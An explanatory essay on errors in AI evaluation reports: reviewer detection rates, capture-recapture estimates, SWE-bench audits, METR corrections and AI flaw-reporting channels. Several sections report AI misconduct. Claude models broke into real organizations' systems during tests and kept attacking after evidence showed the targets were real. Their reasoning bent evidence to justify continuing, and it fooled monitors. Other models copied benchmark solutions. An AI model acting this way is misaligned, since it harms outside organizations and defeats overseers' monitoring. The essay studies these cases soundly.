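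To find out what the checker missed, the researchers planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, and it caught 60% of them. If 83% of the 4.66 mistakes it flags in a typical paper are genuine, and these are 60% of the total, a rough estimate of the total is 4.66 × 0.83 / 0.60, or about 6.5 mistakes per paper.

This calculation assumes that planted mistakes are as hard to find as natural ones, which is doubtful. Software engineers used to plant bugs in programs for the same purpose, and *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) cites the objection that planted bugs are much easier to find. The reasoning that led an author to make a natural error without noticing it may well mislead the reviewer too. If planted mistakes are easier to find, the checker caught less than 60% of the natural ones, and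 a typical paper contains more than 6.5 of them.

An AI system can detect errors well and still be a poor reviewer. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* that today's AI systems should not write reviews of papers, and that anyone proposing to use them should test them properly first. They give two main pieces of evidence. AI-written reviews resembled each other more than human ones did, both on the same paper and across papers. The researchers also had a language model rewrite papers to get higher scores from the AI reviewers without improving the science, and the scores rose by an average of 0.45 points.

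The second finding seems to me more serious, because if restyling a paper is enough to raise its score, the score partly measures style. Similar wording doesn't prove that two reviewers missed the same errors, and Litvak's systems clearly found different ones. Baumann and colleagues also found that human scores predicted a conference's final decisions better than AI scores did. That is weaker evidence, because those decisions were also human judgments and may have been wrong.

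Baumann and colleagues also go further than the evidence when they extend their objections to AI scores to every use of an AI reader. They describe a survey at another conference, AAAI, in which respondents preferred AI reviews to human ones on six of nine criteria, including identifying technical errors, but also thought the AI reviews were more likely to contain technical errors of their own. This supports having models list possible mistakes for a person to check, but not having them grade a report. It is safest to treat Claude's review in Anthropic's August risk report as such a list.

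### How far two panels agree

Agreement between reviewers is easier to measure than accuracy, since nobody has to know the right answer. In 2021 the organizers of NeurIPS, a large AI conference, had two committees review the same papers without telling the committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that they disagreed about whether to accept 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Committees that accepted papers at random, at the same overall rate, would have disagreed on 35%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. A smaller experiment at the same conference in 2014 gave nearly the same results.

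Much of this disagreement had nothing to do with errors. Committee members who gave feedback on disputed papers said in 48% of their answers that the paper was borderline. Others disagreed about the value of the work. In some cases, though, one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method that the other had missed. The conference eventually rejected four papers over flaws considered fatal, although one committee had accepted them.

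Two committees can also reach the same decision for different reasons. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to divide the reviews of 298 of the NeurIPS papers into separate claims. Only about a third of one committee's claims matched a claim in the other committee's reviews, even when loose matches counted.

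Liu and colleagues had a model check the committees' claims against the papers, and it found that the papers clearly refuted 18% of the concrete ones. Claims made by both committees were wrong about as often as claims made by only one, so agreement was not a sign of accuracy. The true error rate may be lower than 18% because the researchers had only the final papers. If a reviewer complained about a missing comparison and the authors then added it, the model would have marked the complaint as false.

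The area chairs, who summarize the reviews and recommend a decision, nevertheless relied heavily on agreement. They relayed 57% of the issues that three or more reviewers had raised and about 6% of those that only one had raised, and whether an issue was correct made no difference. This is a bad way to find errors, because often only one reviewer will have noticed a subtle mistake. A company deciding which criticisms of its report to act on could easily rely on agreement in the same way.

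Adding reviewers makes decisions only modestly more consistent. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) estimated that two committees would disagree on 20% to 25% of papers at ICLR, another AI conference. Going from two reviewers to four lowers the disagreement in Huang's simulations by about five to eight percentage points, according to *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026). *APRES* (2026) found that AI panels agree with each other more than human panels do, particularly when the models come from the same family. However, two copies of one model can agree perfectly and still miss the same error.

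### Estimating what both reviewers missed

The overlap between the errors two reviewers find can also be used to estimate how many errors both missed. Biologists devised the method to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later catch some more. If half of the second catch has marks, then the first catch was probably about half of all the fish. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, point out that the same reasoning applies whenever two people search separately for the same things.

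Suppose that Ana finds 12 errors in a report and Ben finds 10, and that 6 of these are the same. Ben found 6 of Ana's 12, so he seems to catch about half of the errors. His 10 should then be about half of the total, which makes the total 20. In general:

estimated total = (Ana's errors × Ben's errors) / errors in common = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together they have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, so about four remain. If they had only two errors in common, the estimated total would be 60 and they would have found 20 of them. A small overlap suggests that many errors remain in the report.

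When the overlap is small, a difference of one paper changes the estimate a lot. At NeurIPS in 2021, one set of committees flagged 23 papers for ethical review and the other flagged 22, with three in common. The formula gives 23 × 22 / 3, or about 169 papers that deserved a flag. With one more paper in common it would have given about 127, and with one fewer, 253. Each set of committees probably missed many papers that the other flagged, but the figure of 169 is not very reliable.

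The method assumes that Ben is as likely to catch an error Ana missed as one she found. This is usually false, because some errors are easier to find than others. Suppose a report has 20 easy errors, each of which a reviewer has an 80% chance of catching, and 20 hard ones, each with a 10% chance. Ana and Ben will each find about 18 errors, 16 easy and 2 hard. They will have about 13 in common, nearly all of them easy. The estimated total is 18 × 18 / 13, or about 25, but the real total is 40.

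The size of the mistake depends on how strongly the two reviewers' chances of catching an error rise and fall together. If p and q are the average chances that Ana and Ben catch an error, and c is the covariance of their chances across all the errors, then

estimated total ≈ true total × pq / (pq + c)

When Ana and Ben tend to find the same errors easy, c is positive and the estimate is too low. In the example, p and q are both 0.45 and c is 0.1225, so the estimate is 62% of the true total. If the report also has ten errors that neither reviewer could catch, such as an unreported experiment, the estimate doesn't change.

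Briand and colleagues tested estimates of this kind on software requirements documents with a known number of defects. The estimates tended to be too low, and none of the methods was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. Briand and colleagues recommended using at least four inspectors and a version of the method that allows for some defects being harder to find. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that real inspections violate the method's assumptions, which leads to underestimates.

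Other problems push the estimate up. If two of Ben's ten errors are false alarms that Ana didn't share, he has found only eight real errors, and the estimated total should be 12 × 8 / 6, or 16 rather than 20. The estimate also rises if Ana and Ben describe one error so differently that an editor counts it as two. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization (2026)* explains that ecologists have the same problem with genetic sampling, where a laboratory mistake can create a "ghost" animal that nobody catches again, so the population seems larger than it is. Specialization can also raise the estimate, because if Ana checks only the statistics and Ben only the biology, they will find few of the same errors even if both are thorough.

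With more reviewers, researchers can use the number of issues that only one person raised. Liu and colleagues applied a formula of this kind to the NeurIPS reviews:

estimated total = issues found + ((m − 1) / m) × f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1))

Here m is the number of reviewers, f₁ is the number of issues that exactly one of them raised, and f₂ is the number that exactly two raised. Suppose eight reviewers find 27 issues, of which 22 were raised by only one reviewer each and three by two reviewers each. The formula estimates about 51 unseen issues, for a total of about 78. If most of the issues had each come from several reviewers, the formula would have added very few.

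From the real reviews, Liu and colleagues estimated about 90 issues for a typical paper. On average, a single reviewer raised about 6% of the estimated total, and a committee of three or four raised about 18%. The detection rates at the BMJ were much higher, but they covered only major errors that the researchers had planted. Liu and colleagues counted every point a reviewer might make, including matters of opinion and false criticisms. Their estimate leaves out anything that no reviewer from the same pool would raise.

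### What carries over to evaluation reports

All of these experiments used academic or software documents, and most reviewers had only the document. Journal reviewers seldom see the data or code behind an analysis, as *(Errors in statistical tests)3* points out, and wouldn't have time to check them. METR's reviewers work on one report for weeks, question the people who wrote it and sometimes see internal data. They probably catch a larger share of the errors than the BMJ's reviewers did, but these trials don't show how much larger.

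Access matters most for errors that reviewers cannot detect from the text, such as the missing answer in Anthropic's staff survey. METR missed this error in March 2026 despite its access, and later learned of it from Anthropic.

Omissions are probably a bigger danger in a company's risk report than in a psychology paper. Researchers who don't say how they calculated an average may have overlooked it, but a company has a commercial reason to leave out a failed safeguard or an alarming test result. METR got a useful answer about training pressure on the model's reasoning because it knew to ask. Litvak's systems had no list of questions to ask, and nobody told them that something was missing.

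A standard list of required information, such as STREAM, makes omissions visible to reviewers. In the BMJ-style evidence on checklists, emailed reminders seem to do little, but a reminder leaves all the work to the reviewer. Liu and colleagues had a language model fill in a checklist and gave the answers to reviewers. In an experiment with 20 people, this roughly halved the error in the reviewers' ranking of papers, measured against the conference's own ranking. The result shows that a completed checklist makes reviewers more consistent, but not yet whether it helps them find more omissions.

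Two teams reviewing the same risk report could use the overlap estimate, but only if they worked separately, which METR and Anthropic's internal reviewers did not do in 2025. Suppose Ana had sent Ben her notes and he had spent his time confirming her points, so that they had nine errors in common instead of six. The formula would then give 12 × 10 / 9, or about 13, which is the number they had found between them. The report would appear to have no errors left when it had seven more. Sharing notes may still help the reviewers, but each team should write down and date its own list first.

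AI reviewers could be a cheap third team. GPT-5.5 cost Litvak about 30 cents a paper, so a company or an outside group could run models from several developers on every draft. The results of Baumann and colleagues suggest that outside reviewers should choose the models and keep their instructions private. Otherwise, a company could run the reviewer on its own drafts and keep rewriting until the criticisms stop, without fixing anything.

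A planted-error trial of evaluation reports would be fairly easy to set up. A developer could take an old report, change some numbers in the text, delete some important facts, and put other errors only in the test records. One team of reviewers would get the report alone, and a second would also get the records and be able to question an employee. The organizers would count false alarms as well as planted errors found. The employee would have to know about the planted errors and answer questions truthfully without volunteering anything, because volunteering the missing facts would make the second team look better than it is.

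## Errors found after publication

Until someone runs such a trial, the best evidence about errors in evaluation reports comes from people who recheck published results. They often find the fault in a benchmark rather than in one developer's work. A faulty benchmark can cause the same error in dozens of system cards, and the people who can fix the benchmark usually can't amend the cards.

### An audit of SWE-bench Verified

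SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. A model gets a project's code and a description of a bug, and writes a fix. A program then runs tests that the model hasn't seen. Some check that the bug is gone, and the rest check that nothing else has broken. The fix has to pass all of them.

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an older benchmark. Three engineers had independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. Developers across the industry then used the benchmark to advertise new models. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting its own scores and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

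The best score on the benchmark had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to flaws in the benchmark. It reviewed the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked any that an engineer flagged. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

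In 49 of the 82 faulty tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one set of tests requires a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't in the description, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In another 26, the tests covered things the description hadn't asked for. One of these tasks was based on a programmer's fix for three bugs, and its description covers only one of them, but its tests check all three. The other seven tasks had miscellaneous faults.

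The 59.4% error rate applies only to the problems OpenAI chose because a strong model kept failing them, and those are the most likely to be broken. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 82 in 500, or 16.4%. This minimum is high for a benchmark in which three reviewers had approved every problem.

OpenAI's figure is also well above an earlier estimate. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, written for Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, Brand and Denain (2025) put the benchmark's error rate between 5% and 10%. They checked by hand 40 of the 85 problems that none of the top five systems had solved, and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gave an error rate of about 6% for the benchmark, and extending it to problems that only one or two systems had solved gave 10%. They judged strictly to get an upper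 bound. OpenAI examined more problems and found a larger share of them faulty, possibly because more people looked at each one.

Both audits sampled failures. This is a sensible way to find out why models fail, but it can't reveal tests that accept wrong solutions, because models pass those tests. Anthropic similarly followed up only the high answers in its staff survey.

*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (METR, 2026) reports that project maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, would have rejected many AI-written fixes that passed the benchmark's tests. The four maintainers who reviewed the fixes came from three of the benchmark's twelve projects, and those three supply 95 of its 500 problems. A maintainer may reject a working fix because it is badly written, so not every rejected fix is a wrong answer. But the score overstates how much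 of the models' work a project could use.

### Problems seen in training

OpenAI's other complaint was contamination, meaning that models had seen the problems or their solutions during training. The benchmark's problems come from public code, which developers commonly use to train models. OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a setting called `edit_only` that the description doesn't clearly request. GPT-5.2 recalled in its chain of thought that a particular release of the software had introduced that setting.

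OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models: a version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. It gave GPT-5 the official fix and the tests for each problem, and 15 turns to elicit details that the other model could only have produced from memory. One AI judge graded the answers, and another checked the worst cases to make sure that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. For some problems, all three models reproduced the official fix or exact details of the description. OpenAI gave examples but no count of such cases, so nobody can use its results to subtract the effect of contamination from a score.

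Contamination matters most on problems with bad tests, which are also the poorest measures of skill. A model that wasn't trained on the official fix is unlikely to name its function `get_annotation`, as the test requires, while a model that has memorized the fix will pass.

OpenAI also competes on this benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* notes that it may have a strategic motive, since contamination can make rivals look better, especially the developers of open-source models. But OpenAI listed its own model among the contaminated ones, and anyone can compare its examples with the public code. The possible motive is therefore more a reason to want a second audit than to dismiss this one. Epoch AI, which does not sell models, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

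### The recommended replacement

In the February article, OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind. The best score on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Pro too, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and withdrew its advice.

An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 problems. OpenAI then had AI agents investigate each flagged problem several times, running the tests and reading the surrounding code, before a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken problems, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged problem and formed an opinion before they saw the AI analysis. They judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30%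 of the benchmark was broken. The true figure could be higher, because neither the agents nor the engineers examined the 445 problems that the filter had not flagged.

The engineers and the AI agents disagreed most about tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. Such tests are easy to overlook because they don't produce a suspicious failure.

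The scores show that models pass many broken problems. The best model scored 80.3%, or about 587 passes. If the engineers were right, only 482 problems were sound, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Using the agents' lower count of broken problems, it must have passed at least 56. It may have guessed some of the hidden requirements, and weak tests may have let some incomplete fixes through. It may also have cheated. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

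### The arithmetic of a faulty grader

A grader can reject right answers or accept wrong ones, and the two errors push a score in opposite directions. Let p be the share of tasks that a model truly solves, r the share of its right answers that the grader rejects, and a the share of its wrong answers that the grader accepts. Then

observed score = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a

The first term counts the right answers that get through, and the second counts the wrong ones. Solving for p gives

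p = (observed score − a) / (1 − r − a)

Suppose a model scores 70%, and the grader rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones. The true rate is 0.65 / 0.85, or about 76%. In 1,000 attempts, the model gets about 765 right and 235 wrong. The grader accepts about 688 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones, for a total of 700.

With this grader, even a perfect model would score only 90%. As scores approach 90%, the differences between models depend less on skill and more on which models happen to satisfy the faulty tests.

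If r and a are the same for every model, the ranking stays correct (as long as they add up to less than 1). The gaps merely shrink, so that a true lead of ten points appears here as 8.5. The ranking can change when the grader's errors fall unevenly, as with these invented models:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate (p) | 80% | 76% | 65% |
| Right answers rejected (r) | 15% | 5% | 10% |
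| Wrong answers accepted (a) | 5% | 5% | 30% |
| Observed score | 69% | 73.4% | 69% |

Model A is the best of the three, but Model B scores higher on the benchmark because it was exposed to some of the official fixes and uses the names that the tests require. Model C ties with A because it has learned to write code that passes weak tests without fixing the bug.

By OpenAI's figures, faulty problems could cause a similar reversal on SWE-bench Verified. Suppose two models each pass 400 of the 500 problems. The first passes none of the 82 faulty problems, so it has solved 400 of the 418 sound ones, or 96%. The second passes 31 faulty problems, the same as the number of near-impossible problems GPT-5.2 solved, so it has solved only 369 of the sound ones, or 88%. If the second model passed one more problem, it would rank above the better model.

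Auditors can estimate the true rate without knowing r or a by checking a random sample of passes and a random sample of failures. If the answers are right in 98% of the sampled passes and 25% of the sampled failures, the estimate is 0.70 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.25, again about 76%. OpenAI's audits don't supply these numbers because they judged problems rather than answers, and began with the problems that looked suspicious.

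A developer's incentive to look for wrongly rejected answers depends on the test. OpenAI has a strong commercial interest in finding them on a coding benchmark, where corrections raise the score. On a test of bioweapons skill, a higher score might delay a release, so outsiders have more reason to check the answers marked wrong.

### From three incidents to four

Some published errors are missing cases rather than wrong scores. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. During tests, the models were supposed to attack practice targets without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic had started looking for such incidents a week earlier, after OpenAI disclosed an attack on Hugging Face, and had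 reviewed 141,006 test runs.

In a second report, which Infosecurity Magazine dates to September 9, Anthropic raised the number of incidents from three to four. The original count was a reporting error, separate from the problems with the models and the test set-up. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access.

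Anthropic found the missing set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, which was going to investigate the incidents independently. The set contained an incident from January 2026 involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so the July statement that the earliest incidents dated from April was also wrong. Anthropic might not have found the error if it had not had to prepare the material for METR.

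Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. These transcripts included training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

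Finding the four known incidents again served as a small planted-error trial of the new search. The result is encouraging but weak, because a search that catches only half of all incidents would still catch all four about one time in sixteen. Anthropic also already knew what those four looked like. Claude can also misjudge other Claude models by accepting their faulty reasoning. When Anthropic tested a separate set of monitors that read a model's reasoning, the monitors missed the most serious of the incidents because they too accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated.

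In the September report, Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it had called them closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models had apparently believed that everything they reached was part of the exercise. It based this mostly on the models' own written reasoning. In September it wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". It now also attributed the incidents to recklessness in the models and to biased reasoning, in which they interpreted evidence in whatever way justified carrying on.

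New experiments had led Anthropic to revise its view. Its researchers restarted the models from various points in the transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. When the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 admitted more often that it might do harm but mostly kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

In the most reassuring case from July, an internal research model had stopped on realizing that its target was real. Anthropic cited this as grounds for "cautious optimism", while warning that three incidents were not a controlled comparison. When the case was rerun, the same model continued its attack in most of the runs, so its good behavior may have been luck. Correcting the explanation required new experiments, because a wider search could correct only the number of incidents.

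### Ways to change a published finding

Anthropic promised in the July post to update it if any details changed. On August 3 it added a dated note correcting the name of an evaluation. But on September 9, when Anthropic announced the fourth incident in a separate report, the post still described three and didn't link to the new report, although this was a larger error than the wrong name.

Publishers can change a finding in several ways, and readers learn much more from some than from others. Recomputing the results, as METR did in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), takes the most work.

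| Form | What readers of the page can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Silent edit | Only the new text | OpenAI's hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra, which changed twice in little more than a day |
| Dated note | What changed and when | Anthropic's note of August 3 |
| Change log with version numbers | Every change, and whether it should affect scores | Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified |
| Recomputed results | Old and new figures side by side | METR's revised time horizons |
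| Withdrawal | That the publisher no longer stands by the finding | OpenAI's retraction of its advice to use SWE-bench Pro |

A silent edit is the worst way to correct a published error, because it fixes the error only for new readers. Someone who wrote down the old figure can't tell whether they copied it wrongly or the publisher changed it.

Version numbers help readers decide which scores they can compare. On February 12, 2026, Epoch AI moved its version of SWE-bench Verified to 2.0.0 after upgrading the software around the models and raising the token limits. It reran key models, and their scores rose significantly. Its next three log entries cover changes that Epoch AI said should not affect existing scores. Readers can therefore tell that a score from 2025 should not be compared with one from March 2026.

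That warning is necessary because the software around a model can change its score substantially, as it did for GPT-6 Astra. Developers have also used different numbers of SWE-bench Verified problems. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477, while Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 and later models on all 500.

### METR's revised time horizons

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model is expected to complete half the time. In January 2026, METR revised the set of tasks used to estimate it, adding 73, removing 15 and updating 53, for a total of 228. Most of the removals and updates addressed confusing descriptions, scoring errors, or tasks that a model could easily pass by cheating.

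The new tasks raised the horizons of new models and lowered those of old ones. For example, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Progress since 2023 therefore looked faster, with the horizon doubling every 131 days instead of every 165. METR described this as 20% more rapid progress, but a doubling time about 20% shorter means about 26% more doublings a year.

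Most of the new estimates fell within the margins of error that METR had published with the old ones. GPT-5's old estimate was 138 minutes, with a range of 68 to 281, so anyone who had quoted the range was still right after the revision, but anyone who had quoted only the 138 minutes was not.

METR published the old and new figures in one table, along with the data. It recalculated the figures for only 14 of 33 models, partly because some models were no longer available and others were too far behind the best models to affect the trend. The old figures for the other 19 are still in circulation, and readers shouldn't rank them against the new ones.

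Five weeks later METR corrected a mistake in its statistics. It fits a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's software had penalized large values of β, which made every curve slightly too flat. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks. If β is 1, the curve reaches 50% at 8 hours. If the penalty pushes β down to 0.9, the curve reaches 50% at 9.3 hours, so the model looks better than it is.

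METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting an error lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The horizons of the strongest models changed more because the set contains few tasks long enough for them to fail, so their horizons depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

METR reasoned that one mistake might mean there were others, so it tried a range of assumptions. Most lowered the estimates for recent models. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on all the tasks but only about 7 hours on those METR had kept private. METR attributed the drop to a few public tasks on which the model did very well, apparently legitimately. The results generally stayed within METR's margins of error, which are very wide. But if most reasonable alternatives lower a figure, the next revision will probably lower it too.

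### A reader's question

Readers may notice that a finding is unclear even when they can't show that it is wrong. After METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, readers raised questions in the comments on the forum LessWrong. In one reply, Lucas Sato of METR confirmed that METR had tested the version called gpt-5-thinking and agreed that it would be good to specify this. He added that OpenAI's system card was clearer on the point.

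In another reply, Sato said METR had redacted details of its assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report to OpenAI. He repeated METR's statement that the redactions had not affected its conclusions. Because the question and reply were public, other readers also learned more about the missing material.

An exchange in the comments takes little time or effort, and it works well for ambiguities that an author can settle from memory. But someone who reads only the report won't see the answer and could still attribute the results to the wrong version of GPT-5, so the author should copy the answer into the report with a date.

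### Who hears about a correction

A correction reaches people who return to the original page or follow its publisher closely. It may not reach someone who copied the old figure into a slide, a news story or another company's system card, and even publishers can overlook old figures in their own material.

On December 5, 2026, OpenAI's February article still recommended SWE-bench Pro directly under its title, months after the company retracted the advice. Developers who find that article first will learn that one benchmark is broken and see a recommendation for another that OpenAI also considers broken. Epoch AI's page carries the label "Flawed" but still gives the earlier error estimate of 5% to 10%, which is below the minimum that OpenAI's audit implies.

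METR keeps a dated list of updates on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and mentioned the statistical correction in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In the March 3 entry, METR reports correcting a mistake but doesn't give the size or direction of the change in the figures. After the May 2026 update, the page's FAQ still gave GPT-5's horizon as about 2 hours and 17 minutes, the figure from before the January revision.

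News reports have the same problem. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* was accurate when it appeared, before the fourth incident came to light. Infosecurity Magazine covered that incident, but its readers are mostly security professionals. Most corrections are also less newsworthy than another hacking incident, and a changed benchmark score will rarely get a second story.

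An old system card may also accurately report a result from a benchmark that later turned out to be faulty. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* reports that the researchers Koyejo and Truong hope to work with benchmarking organizations to correct or remove flawed benchmarks. That would make future scores more accurate, but someone would still have to add a note to the old cards.

Leaderboards can warn readers about errors found after publication, since that is where people look up scores. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should have an audit trail. It would show the results of audits, the hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset of problems. The second score is the most useful of these because readers could see whether a model's lead remains without the broken problems.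 For SWE-bench Verified, it would separate the two models that tied on 400 passes.

In October 2026, Epoch AI announced its Benchmark Reviews in *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026), which sort benchmarks into "verified", "flawed" and "not enough info". Readers who find an old score can look up the benchmark there instead of searching for audits, but they will only do so if they suspect that something may have changed. Authors who quote a score should therefore give its version and date, and publishers who replace a finding should link to the new one from the old page.

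## Channels for reporting flaws, and what surveys find

Most of the corrections described so far began with the organization that had published the error. Outsiders who find a problem need somewhere to report it, and nearly every existing channel is for flaws in AI models, not errors in evaluation reports. These channels are modeled on coordinated disclosure, a computer security practice in which a researcher privately reports a flaw to the people who can fix it and agrees with them on when to publish.

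### One report from discovery to fix

Spring and Householder (2021) divide the handling of a software vulnerability into discovery, intake of the report, analysis, coordination, disclosure and response. They ask what would change if flaws in machine learning received the same public identifiers as software bugs. In a hypothetical case that illustrates the difficulties, a student finds a prompt that gets past the biology filter on a company's chatbot about one time in twenty.

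The student first has to choose where to send the report. Developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of report. Longpre and colleagues found that many researchers who study AI flaws did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels, or which flaws each one accepted. If the student sends the prompt to a security team that handles only data leaks, the team may close the report as out of scope.

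The next problem is evidence. A good report of an ordinary bug lists steps that reproduce it every time, but a chatbot's answers vary between runs. If an employee tries the student's prompt ten times, the chance that it never works is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and the employee may reasonably conclude that the flaw isn't real. For a flaw that appears in a share p of attempts, the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

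n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

If p is 5%, that is 59 attempts. The student should therefore report how many attempts they made, how many worked, and the model's exact version and settings. Most of the forms that Longpre and colleagues examined have a specific field only for the model's name. But Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people can use it through Anthropic's website, its programming interface or another company's product. A company can also update an online model without telling users, after which nobody outside the company can reproduce the flaw.

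During triage, the company decides whether the report is valid, how urgent it is and who should act. Urgency depends heavily on whether the student has already posted the prompt or is about to. Recipients of flaw reports told Longpre and colleagues that they needed this information, but only Google and the CERT Coordination Center, a vulnerability-handling group at Carnegie Mellon University, ask for it on their forms.

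The prompt may also work on other companies' models, because attacks often transfer, and the first company is unlikely to pass the warning on to its competitors. A student might want to warn a dozen organizations. Filling in their forms could take a day or more, according to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation put forward SAFE, a platform for sharing AI incidents and near misses across the industry, according to Antipov (2026) in *Linux Foundation представила SAFE*.

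The company then has to fix the flaw. A programmer can correct a faulty line of code and check that the old attack fails. The chatbot's developer can block the student's prompt with a filter, but a reworded prompt may get past it. Retraining the model may make the behavior rarer without removing it, and may change other behavior too. Checking the result takes many attempts. If the prompt fails n times in a row, the developer can be about 95% confident that its success rate is below 3/n. The prompt originally worked 5% of the time, and a hundred failures in a row would show only that the rate is now probably below 3%. It would take about 3,000 failures to show that the rate is probably below 0.1%, and only for this wording of the prompt.

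The last step is to record the flaw publicly. Software vulnerabilities usually receive an identifier in a public list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), where the software's users can look them up. In 2024, AI had no equivalent process for most flaws. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) described the reporting of AI harms as ad hoc and proposed extending coordinated disclosure beyond security to other flaws in AI systems.

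### Twelve reporting systems

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. OpenAI runs two of them, and Anthropic and Google run one each. Security bodies, incident databases and similar organizations run the other eight, which take reports about any company's AI. Three of the 12 allow anonymous reports, nine allow public disclosure, and eight coordinate with other organizations. OpenAI's bug bounty form has seven fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI, has 53.

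These counts describe policies and don't measure what happens to reports. The eight systems that coordinate include Anthropic's form, Google's system and OpenAI's bounty, yet Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw. They chose the 12 systems for their prominence, so the shares don't apply to reporting systems in general. One of the 12, the OECD's, had no public form and was a framework that some governments used internally.

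Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations and found that people who report flaws want short forms, while people who receive reports want enough detail to act. Anonymity also limits detail, because a company can't ask an anonymous student which settings the chatbot had. As a compromise, the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* lets reporters use a pseudonym, and CERT suggests setting up a free email account for anyone who doesn't want to share their own address.

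### FLARE-AI

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI so that a person could send one report to everyone affected. It accepts reports of flaws and incidents involving any general-purpose AI system, so reporters don't first have to work out whether they have found a vulnerability or a hazard.

The first questions on the form are whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. The answers determine which of four types the report falls under (real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard) and which questions come next. The student's prompt has harmed nobody but could help an attacker, so it would probably count as a vulnerability. The form also has a question about child sexual abuse material. Possessing such material can be a crime even when it is evidence of a flaw, so anyone who answers yes gets directions to the appropriate authorities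 and can't submit the report.

FLARE-AI's form has six required fields: the reporter, the AI system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and the time. A reporter can fill in up to 30 in all, including steps to reproduce the flaw, statistics on how often it occurs, and plans for publication. The reporter can download the report and send it manually instead of storing it on FLARE-AI's servers.

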